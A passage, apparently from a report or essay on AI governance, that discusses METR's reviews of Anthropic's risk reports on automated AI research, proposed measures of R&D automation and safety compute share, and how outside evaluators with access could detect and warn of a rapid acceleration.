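Voluntary reports disclose more, but they have been unreliable. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI automated all of it. In November, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one and found that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July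 models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR could find this only because Anthropic gave it access. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that every developer could report, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing and equipment instead of people. It also proposes tracking whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research compute to safety, though it cautioned that some safety research depends more on people than on compute. Anthropic has promised to keep publishing its own figures and to give outside evaluators about as much access as its employees have. Such evaluators could notice an explosion while it was happening and warn others, provided that the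 company kept giving them access and did not redact the warning.
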